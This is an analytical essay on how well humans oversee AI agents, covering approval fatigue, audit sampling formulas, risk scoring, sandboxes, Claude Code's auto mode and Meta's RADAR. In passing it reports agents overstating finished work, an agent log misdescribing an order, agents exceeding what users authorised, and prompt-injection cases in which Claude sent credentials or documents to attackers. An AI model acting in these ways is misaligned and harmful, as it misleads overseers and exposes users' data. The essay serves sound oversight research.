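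Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also used the result to justify making auto mode the default, and a low human score supported that decision.

Other experiments found much higher detection rates under easier conditions. In the app-store study, people initially rejected 87% of risky apps, but they had just passed a quiz on exactly what to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people rejected about 60% of the actions that went too far, which made up seven of the 18 actions in a simulated working day. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, might see dozens of harmless prompts before the one that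 mattered. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but the difference is in the direction the prevalence effect predicts.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic gave a higher figure for prompts, 7%, when it introduced auto mode. Users often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, but a plan also gives them more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is among the least informative formats.

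Developers who review code carefully may still approve commands with little scrutiny. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the code afterwards won't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

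Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may not know how closely they read.

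### Three studies of a computer-use agent

People often want to leave a computer-use agent running and come back to a finished task. They then have to judge whether the result is right from the trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies of how well people do this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets users edit its plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions.

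The researchers began by asking people to supervise three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were wrong in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza
- 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes

In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it six times. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. These failure rates include cases in which people noticed a problem and accepted it, so they don't measure the share of errors that people missed. One participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided this was probably good enough.

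The researchers also tested whether a summary of the trace would help. People judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation linked to screenshots, or a "specification", which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the written explanation and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with the other formats.

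The last study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that combined the trace, a specification and links between them. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that effects on time, accuracy and confidence are comparable:

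*g* ≈ (1 − 3/(4*k* − 1)) × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

For two separate groups, *k* is the total number of observations minus two. The first bracket slightly shrinks the result, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives a standardized difference (*g*) of −0.65. If the times follow a normal curve, the average person with the new display was faster than about 74% of people with the old one.

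Accuracy barely changed, with a *g* of 0.18. People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 with the new one. The averages in the paper also make it possible to work out how many wrong answers they caught:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
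| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The detection rate was therefore 54% with both displays, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections. But people who missed an error were more confident with the new display (*g* = 0.85). They felt about equally sure whether they accepted a right or a wrong answer, whereas with the old display they felt less sure when they accepted a wrong one. A team that asks for a second opinion whenever a reviewer feels unsure would lose a useful signal with the new display.

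With so few participants, these results are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for time and accuracy both include zero, and the interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. The 11 misses with each display came from only 12 people, so they are not fully independent.

The study's conditions probably helped participants spot errors. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each one. Many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

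### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

A sensible process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because an agent can follow one and still get the answer wrong. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise a reader's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only 53% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.85)). Many errors arise when an agent carries out a reasonable step badly. For example, it may search the appetiser section but not scroll far enough down the page to see every recipe. A summary that lists the step as "Search the appetiser section" doesn't show the mistake.

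The trace also comes from the agent whose work the person is checking. Automation bias can therefore mean believing an agent's account of its work over what it actually did, as with the pizza order. The displays in the later studies could reinforce this. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the trace, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist gave it a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these highly visible ticks contributed to people's false confidence.

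A trace also draws attention to the sources the agent used and away from those it ignored. One participant complained that an agent's citations lead people to the sources it chose, so they can't check the answer against anything else. Developers face this problem too, since *Let the Agent Do It?* found that they understand agents largely through outputs, logs and reasoning traces. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

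Hiding the agent's explanations can help when the reviewer is another model. Anthropic shows auto mode's reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

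The same precaution would have greater drawbacks with human reviewers. People in the computer-use studies felt lost when a summary left out the agent's process, and some caught errors by noticing a missing step. One saw that the agent had skipped a check the task required, which was whether the writer of a review had a child.

### Whether people look harder at AI-written code

Labeling code as AI-written may have the opposite effect to a reassuring trace. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers and other practitioners as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label that named a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt it had supposedly received. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so the researchers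 could separate the effect of the label from that of the code's quality.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer, mainly when it was complex. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a 25-line passage. Evidence from real pull requests is mixed. The studies discussed earlier found slightly more human comments or discussion on AI-written changes, but *Let the Agent Do It?* cites another in which pull requests co-written with AI received fewer comments and reviews than purely human ones, and merged faster.

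However, the distance their eyes jumped between stops did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time without reading more thoroughly. That conclusion is questionable, because someone who stops for longer may be thinking harder about the same line. Participants may also have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they used in their review.

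The criteria reviewers use may matter more than the time they spend. Twelve participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and look for untidy code, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A trusting reviewer could therefore spend longer on a passage and still miss a logical fault.

The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of these faults people found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time raised *s*. In the computer-use study, people were faster with one display but caught the same number of wrong answers with both, so review time is an unreliable substitute for a count of errors caught.

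The eye-tracking experiment also provides little evidence about fatigue. People looked at the code in later files for about as long as in earlier ones, but handling four files in an hour with a researcher in the room is very different from handling hundreds of prompts a week.

### What happens over weeks of real approvals

None of these studies shows approval fatigue directly, which would require following the same people through weeks of ordinary work and measuring how many bad actions they catch as approvals accumulate. Anthropic's usage data cover months of real work but do not show which approvals were mistakes. Its experiment with testers measured detection, but only within a session and once per person. The computer-use studies lasted an hour each. The app-store experiment measured detection over weeks, but with few warnings a day and no agent.

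The missing evidence matters because different long-term patterns call for different remedies. Suppose *s* falls from 17% to 5% over a day, as it did over a session among Anthropic's testers. If it recovers fully overnight, a daily limit on prompts would prevent most of the decline. If only half the loss recovers, the next day starts at 11%, and a daily limit helps less than a large permanent cut in prompts.

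Detection could also improve over time, as developers learn which commands are dangerous or suffer the consequences of a careless approval. Alternatively, it could start so low that fatigue could barely reduce it. In that case, the priority would be to give people a better reason to read the first prompt and better information for judging it.

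## What a limited number of human audits can detect

If people cannot read hundreds of prompts carefully, a team can let the agent work and closely examine a small sample of its actions afterwards. Research on AI control, which studies how to safely use AI systems that may not be trustworthy, often assumes a fixed number of human audits, as *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) notes. Financial auditors, factory inspectors and vets have long faced similar limits, and most of their statistical methods also apply to an agent's actions.

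### The chance of catching at least one bad action

Suppose an agent takes *N* = 10,000 actions in a week, *k* of them are bad, and people audit *b* = 100 chosen at random. Each bad action has a *b*/*N*, or 1%, chance of being in the sample. If it is there, the auditor recognises it with probability *s*. The chance of catching that action is therefore *sb*/*N*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *sb*/*N*. The audit finds nothing only if it misses all *k* bad actions, so:

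chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *sb*/*N*)^*k*

If 50 of the agent's actions in a week are serious mistakes and the auditor recognises 90% of the mistakes they see, the audit has a 36% chance of finding at least one, so in most such weeks it finds none. If the auditor recognises only 45%, the chance drops to 20%.

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the same formula for detecting disease in a herd, with the sensitivity of the blood test or swab in place of *s*. The formula is approximate because it treats the bad actions as entering the sample independently, but the error is usually small. *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the US government's audit office (GAO), includes a table in which checking 225 of 500 items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of five errors. The formula also gives 95% if the auditor never misses an error.

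The next table shows how the chance depends on the number of bad actions and the audit budget when *s* is 0.9.

| Bad actions among 10,000 | 100 audits | 500 audits | 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 37% | 61% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sergeant's formula also assumes that the test raises no false alarms. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, defend this assumption for rare diseases because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. An agent's auditors could do the same, but it would take some of their time. If they object to 5% of good actions, 100 audits a week would produce about five false alarms a week but catch a bad action only about once every two weeks.

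A bigger sample doesn't make the auditor better at recognising errors. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, distinguishes the risk that comes from checking only a sample from "nonsampling risk", which includes an auditor's failure to recognise an error in a document they have examined. Nonsampling risk remains even if the auditor examines everything.

### Repeated faults and single irreversible acts

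With 100 audits and *s* = 0.9, each bad action has a 0.9% chance of being caught. On average, an agent will commit about 111 bad actions (1/0.009) before auditors catch one, whether that takes a week or a year. At *s* = 0.45, it will commit about 222.

This may be tolerable when an agent repeats a mistake that people can correct. If it puts the wrong tax rate on invoices, an auditor who finds one wrong invoice can search the log for the others, and the team can correct them and change the agent's instructions. Finding one error is then almost as useful as finding them all. Auditors are also more likely to catch a mistake the longer the agent keeps making it. If the agent makes 50 such mistakes a week, the chance of catching at least one rises from 36% after one week to 84% after four.

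Sampling is nearly useless against a single irreversible act, such as deleting a company's only backup. The chance of catching it is 0.9%, or 0.45% with the weaker auditor. Auditing all 10,000 actions would raise the chance only to 90%, and by then the backup would be gone. Preventing such an act requires a check before it happens or permissions that make it impossible.

Financial auditors also check all of their most important items instead of relying on a sample. Under the PCAOB's standard, they should examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. GAO gives the example of an inventory in which auditors check all 100 items worth over $1,000, half of the 500 items worth $100 to $1,000, and a sample of the rest. A team could similarly review every payment above a set amount before it goes out and audit a sample of the smaller ones later.

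Some errors never enter the population that auditors sample. As the PCAOB points out, an auditor can't find omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones. If an agent fails to refund a customer, its log has no entry for the missing refund. To find the mistake, an auditor would have to sample customers' requests and check what the agent did about each.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question staff at AI companies about research that AI helped to produce, to check whether anyone understands it. The proposal is mainly concerned with a general loss of understanding, and it relies on the fact that sampling is good at detecting widespread faults. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail,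 the same chance requires 90 audits.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, 17 audits would still give a 90% chance of catching at least one when a quarter of projects would fail. Mediocre auditors can therefore find a common problem fairly reliably, but finding a rare one requires many more audits or some way to choose which projects to audit.

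### What clean audits prove

A run of audits that finds no fault still gives some evidence about the error rate, *p*. Each random audit finds a fault with probability *sp*, so *n* audits in a row find none with probability (1 − *sp*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*nsp*). This probability is 5% when *nsp* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore:

*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

If a perfect reviewer audits *n* randomly chosen actions and finds no bad ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad actions is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. After 300 clean audits, the bound is 1%. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad actions they see, the bound is 2%.

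Even expert reviewers can miss many problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites early research in which experienced radiologists missed 30% of positive cases. If auditors missed the same share, 300 clean audits would support a bound of 1.4%. If they did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, the bound would be about 7%.

A bound of 1% still allows up to 100 bad actions in every 10,000. A team whose reviewer catches half of the bad actions would need 6,000 clean audits to support a bound of 0.1%, and six million to show that disastrous actions happen less than once in a million.

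A reviewer who misses errors also makes tests that allow a few errors less reliable. In GAO's example of acceptance sampling, inspectors check 180 of 2,500 records and accept the whole batch if they find six errors or fewer. This plan has about a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 5.8% of records are wrong. If the inspectors notice only half of the errors, the chance rises to about 73%. GAO cautions that acceptance sampling suits a steady stream of similar items, such as ball bearings. An agent's work may vary far more.

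It is tempting to read the 95% bound as a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1%. What it means is that an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean run at most 5% of the time. How likely a serious fault is after the audits also depends on how likely it was before them. Sergeant gives a formula for updating this estimate:

chance of no fault = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *qS*)

Here *q* is the chance, before the audits, that the agent has a fault, and *S* is the chance that the audits would find the fault if it exists. Suppose a team runs enough audits to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of its agent's actions. If the audits find nothing, the team should be about 95% confident that there is no such fault if it had put the chance of one at 50% beforehand, but only 69% confident if it had put the chance at 90%.

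This confidence falls as the agent changes. Suppose the first team then installs an update that has a 10% chance of introducing a fault of the same size. Before any new audits, the team's confidence drops from 95% to about 86%. Another clean set of audits on the updated agent would raise it to 99%.

Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can also mislead. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this can backfire in later calculations, and argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For instance, a team might compare an old agent, whose measured error rate is 0.5%, with a new one that has passed 300 audits by a perfect reviewer. If the team treats the new agent's 1% upper bound as its error rate, the new agent appears to make errors twice as often. Yet the old agent would have only about a 22% chance of passing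 300 such audits, so the results are mild evidence that the new one is better.

The bound is also too optimistic if the audited actions come from only a few sessions. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that cows from the same herd tend to resemble each other, so ten cows from one herd provide less information than ten from different herds. The design effect, *D*, measures how much larger a clustered sample must be to provide the same information:

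*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of items audited from each cluster, and ρ measures how similar items in a cluster are. ρ is 0 when they are no more alike than any other items and 1 when they are identical. If auditors check ten actions from each of 30 sessions and ρ is 0.2, *D* is 2.8. Their 300 audits are then equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the bound for a perfect reviewer rises from 1% to roughly 2.8%.

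A similar problem probably arises with agents, because a misunderstanding early in a session can affect everything that follows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent keeps and reuses a mistaken result, and others in which one error causes several more. Auditors could reduce the problem by sampling one action from each of 300 sessions, but would then have to understand 300 tasks instead of 30.

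### Letting a risk score choose what people see

A team can make better use of a small budget by having software score every action and sending the riskiest to people, much as Meta does with code changes. Suppose a score flags 1,000 of the 10,000 actions and captures 30 of the 50 bad ones. The share of flagged actions that are bad is then:

(share of bad actions captured × *p*) / share of all actions flagged = (0.6 × 0.005)/0.1 = 3%

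Bad actions make up 3% of the 1,000 flagged actions, six times their share among all actions. They are still about as rare as the targets in many laboratory studies of the prevalence effect, and reviewers may also look less closely if the other 970 warnings turn out to be false.

Reviewers would find a flagged list much easier to take seriously if half the actions on it were bad. For such a list to still include 30 bad actions, the score could wrongly flag only 30 of the 9,950 good ones, or 0.3%, compared with 9.7% in the example.

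The score is still a large improvement if the team keeps its budget at 100 audits and draws them at random from the flagged actions. With *s* = 0.9, the chance of catching at least one bad action rises from 36% to 94%. This advantage disappears only if the detection rate falls to about 0.15.

The team could instead ask people to read all 1,000 flagged actions. At *s* = 0.9 they would catch 27 of the 50 bad ones, and at *s* = 0.45 they would catch 13 or 14. But the reviewers would have ten times as much to read, so if their total time stayed the same, they would have 30 seconds for each audit instead of five minutes.

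A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates how asking people to review more actions can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one until reliability falls to 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the system let through 39% of dangerous actions when the reviewer saw all 125 actions, but only 22% when the reviewer saw the riskiest 72%. Reviewing harmless actions had made the reviewer less reliable on the dangerous ones.

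The best share of actions to review in practice could be very different. The simulation assumes the fatigue it was meant to study, and two-thirds of its actions were dangerous, compared with only 3% in the flagged list above.

A risk score helps most when people can check only a few cases. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent handling airline bookings and changes. Its method chose which scenarios to test based on their features, the harm a failure would do, and the failures found so far. With a budget of 50 trials, the method found 86% of the harm-weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. No human had to recognise these failures, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers would notice them.

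The riskiest actions are not always the best ones to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend not only on risk but also on an error's impact, the effort review takes, and whether a reviewer could do anything about the error. A suspicious email that has already gone out may deserve less urgent attention than a slightly suspicious payment that someone can still cancel.

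A team that audits only flagged actions learns nothing about the 20 bad actions that its score missed. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some audits at random, even when auditors select others by signs of risk. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a related design in which a model rates every item and people rate a sample. People rate more of the kinds of items for which the model predicts their judgments poorly.

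Choosing items for human audit at random protects the estimate even when the automatic scores are bad. In simulations, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines AI judges' ratings with human audits. The method became less efficient with poor judges, but it remained statistically valid when they were biased, shared the same errors, or gave reversed ratings on about 8% of items. However, it treats the human label as the correct answer, so it can't correct for errors that people miss.

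Random audits of the unflagged actions may also take a long time to reveal a weak score. If 20 of the 9,000 unflagged actions are bad, a perfect reviewer who audits 300 of the 9,000 will find no bad actions about half the time. A clean result would still be consistent with about 90 bad actions, three times as many as the score captured.

### More audits or longer ones

The formulas for catching a bad action and for interpreting clean audits use the detection rate *s* and the number of audits only as a product. A team that halves the time per audit to do twice as many therefore gains only if *s* falls by less than half, and loses if *s* falls by more than half.

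In Lijo's model, each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before, so many short audits would find more errors than a few long ones if reviewers could start work immediately. But they first need time to learn what the user asked for and what the agent had already done. The table assumes that this takes five minutes per audit, that an error then takes five minutes to find on average, and that the team has 1,000 minutes in total. As before, 50 of 10,000 actions are bad.

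| Checking time per audit | Number of audits | Detection rate (*s*) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 143 | 33% | 21% |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 63% | 27% |
| 10 minutes | 67 | 86% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 95% | 21% |

Very short audits waste most of the budget on preparation, while very long ones spend it on actions that the reviewer has almost finished checking. The middle rows differ only slightly, so a team that doesn't know its own numbers loses little by choosing a medium length.

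Little direct evidence exists on how *s* changes with the time spent per review of agents' work. In the computer-use study, people caught a quarter more wrong answers with the list of requirements than with the written explanation, but they took about a third longer, so they would have caught slightly fewer per hour with the list. The comparison is weak because the tasks also differed.

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence that would expose the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests for specific problems. Another ten minutes of the same checks might have made them more confident without raising *s*.

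Short audits can also miss a whole class of errors. Suppose auditors can spot half of an agent's bad actions by reading them, but can spot the other half only by running the code. If they only read, *s* might be 0.9 for the first group, but it is zero for the second. Ten thousand clean audits would then put no upper bound on the rate of errors in the second group, whereas 300 clean audits using a slower method that catches half of those errors would support a bound of 2%.

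Someone has to check every action that is too dangerous to leave to sampling. In Lijo's model, increasing the checking time from 5 to 15 minutes cuts the chance of missing a bad action from 37% to 5%. The extra ten minutes could be a poor use of time on an ordinary file edit but a very good one on the deletion of a backup, provided the reviewer checks before the agent acts.

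## Asking for approval less often

A developer who gets 200 permission prompts a day can't spend ten minutes on each. There is time for careful checks only if the agent asks less often, but any prompt that a team removes might have let the developer stop a harmful action.

Let *h* be the share of bad actions that still trigger a prompt after the cut. Reviewers then catch *h* × *s* of all bad actions, so they catch more than before only if:

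*h* × new *s* > old *s*

In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught when prompted fell from about 17% to 5% over a session. If fewer prompts kept that share at 17%, reviewers would catch more dangerous commands overall as long as at least 30% of those commands still triggered a prompt. But reviewers would still approve most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a good way of cutting prompts also makes the remaining actions safer, whether or not anyone reviews them.

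### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limiting what an agent can access reduces the number of actions people have to approve. For example, if an agent can't access a company's payment system, nobody has to review payments from it. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Code by adding a sandbox, where the agent can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. The agent runs most commands there without asking, which reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%.

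For a developer with 200 prompts a day, that would leave 32. Half an hour of reviewing would then allow 56 seconds per prompt instead of 9. Bad actions would also be more common among the remaining prompts. If two of the original 200 actions were bad and both still triggered a prompt, the error rate *p* would rise from 1% to about 6%.

Isolation can also prevent harm that a human approver would probably allow. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The colleague had supplied the instructions, so they had little reason to reject the actions that followed. A sandbox that blocked the upload would have stopped the theft.

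However, a sandbox can leak data through any connection it permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the sandbox checked only the destination. Anthropic now also checks whose account the upload uses. Anthropic also warns that an agent with write access to a project can still damage its code from inside the sandbox.

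Isolation has practical drawbacks as well. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a company's security software can't monitor. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. In an early version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any startup failure made the product unusable. Sandboxes also have to be reconfigured whenever the agent needs a new capability.

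A sandbox that lets users make exceptions brings back some of the problem of approval fatigue. Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox if the user agrees, so a tired user can still approve something dangerous. The early version of Cowork had no way to grant such exceptions, which was safer but left users stuck when they had a legitimate need for one.

Narrow permissions can replace many small approvals with one larger decision. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records, sets rules for expenses, and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits, but an error within them can still go through.

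People don't always write such narrow rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and a further 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. A developer who allows any Python program to avoid prompts about a test script has also allowed a program that deletes the database.

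### Rules for each type of action

A team can decide in advance which types of action need approval. IMDA lists the full set of default rules in Tencent's CodeBuddy:

| Type of action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval lasts for the session |
| Running shell commands | Approval is permanent for that project or command |
| Making network requests | Approval required |
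| Using external tools | Allow, ask or deny, with an extra check the first time the agent connects to a tool server |

Users and organisations can adjust these defaults for each project. IMDA suggests that looser rules may suit a prototype with no real passwords, while a project connected to live systems needs stricter ones.

The weakness of these rules is that actions of the same type can differ greatly in risk. For example, reading a file of passwords is riskier than reading a help page. Permanent approval increases the risk because the developer may have been looking at a harmless example when they gave it.

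CodeBuddy partly guards against the misuse of permanent approvals by monitoring commands for suspicious additions. Suppose a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation. If the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. However, it can miss a harmful command that looks normal.

Dayos, a business software company, sorts whole tasks instead of single commands. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, although the user confirms the result and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle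 the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

Engineers at Dayos therefore approve about a third as many requests as they would if every request needed approval. However, people must do the riskiest work themselves, and if a category is wrongly exempted, every request in it goes ahead without approval. For example, Dayos treats requests for access as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access from the wrong person, but that person will still know what they read.

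### Letting software approve low-risk actions

Software can judge individual actions as well as types of action. Claude Code's auto mode does both. It lets the agent read files and edit the project without further checks, and sends riskier actions, such as most shell commands, to an AI reviewer. The reviewer's quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders anything the first flagged. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

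In a test that Anthropic published when it introduced auto mode, the AI reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, which puts *s* at 0.83. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite its history.

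The first check alone missed only 6.6% of the excessive actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second check let more excessive actions through. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for far fewer interruptions, but still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Meta uses software on a much larger scale to cope with the growth in code that Adams and colleagues describe. Its system, Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (RADAR), approves low-risk code changes in several stages:

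1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. If a program applies a fixed edit throughout the code, people can vet the program once and let its changes skip the risk score and AI review.
2. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules, among other things. An AI tool that repeats a standard task, such as removing unused code, needs 60 days without a production incident and must stay within a daily limit.
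3. A statistical model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5%. For changes by AI tools, the cutoff is usually the safest 20%, or 50% for tools with a good record.
4. A language model reads the code. It must be able to put every part of the change into a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person.
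5. A change that passes these stages and the automated tests can land, which means it joins the shared code. Changes by AI tools land after a delay during which a person can still reject them. Some human-written changes get a human review after landing, while those that meet stricter criteria get none.

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and landed about 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reversed one third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

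RADAR selects safer changes, so these ratios do not show that it reviews code better than people do. Suppose that one in 5,000 simple changes and one in 100 complex changes cause an incident, whoever reviews them. If Meta sent all the simple changes to RADAR and all the complex ones to people, RADAR's incident rate would be one fiftieth of the human reviewers' rate, even if neither caught any errors.

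The risk score alone could produce a large difference of this kind. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate and the others at 0.44 times, a 13.5-fold difference.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They report that safety did not decline when Meta raised a risk-score cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. But they give the same two ratios for the whole set of changes, without separate figures for before and after the cutoff was raised, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

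Some better evidence for RADAR is that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But they made this judgment in hindsight, and it leaves out harm that nobody recorded as an incident.

RADAR saves time. Median time in review was 35% lower for changes that went through RADAR than for human-reviewed changes, though simpler changes would probably have been faster anyway. But engineers learn about each other's code by reviewing it, and they lose that opportunity when software approves a change.

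### A randomised trial of less human reading

A randomised trial avoids RADAR's selection problem because chance decides which cases go to which kind of review. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 105,934 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

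AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* puts the reduction in radiologists' reading at 44%. If that means 44% fewer readings, only about one mammogram in eight had a second reader. Detection nevertheless improved:

| | Two readers | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (*s*) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (1 − *f*) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
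| Cancers diagnosed after screening missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

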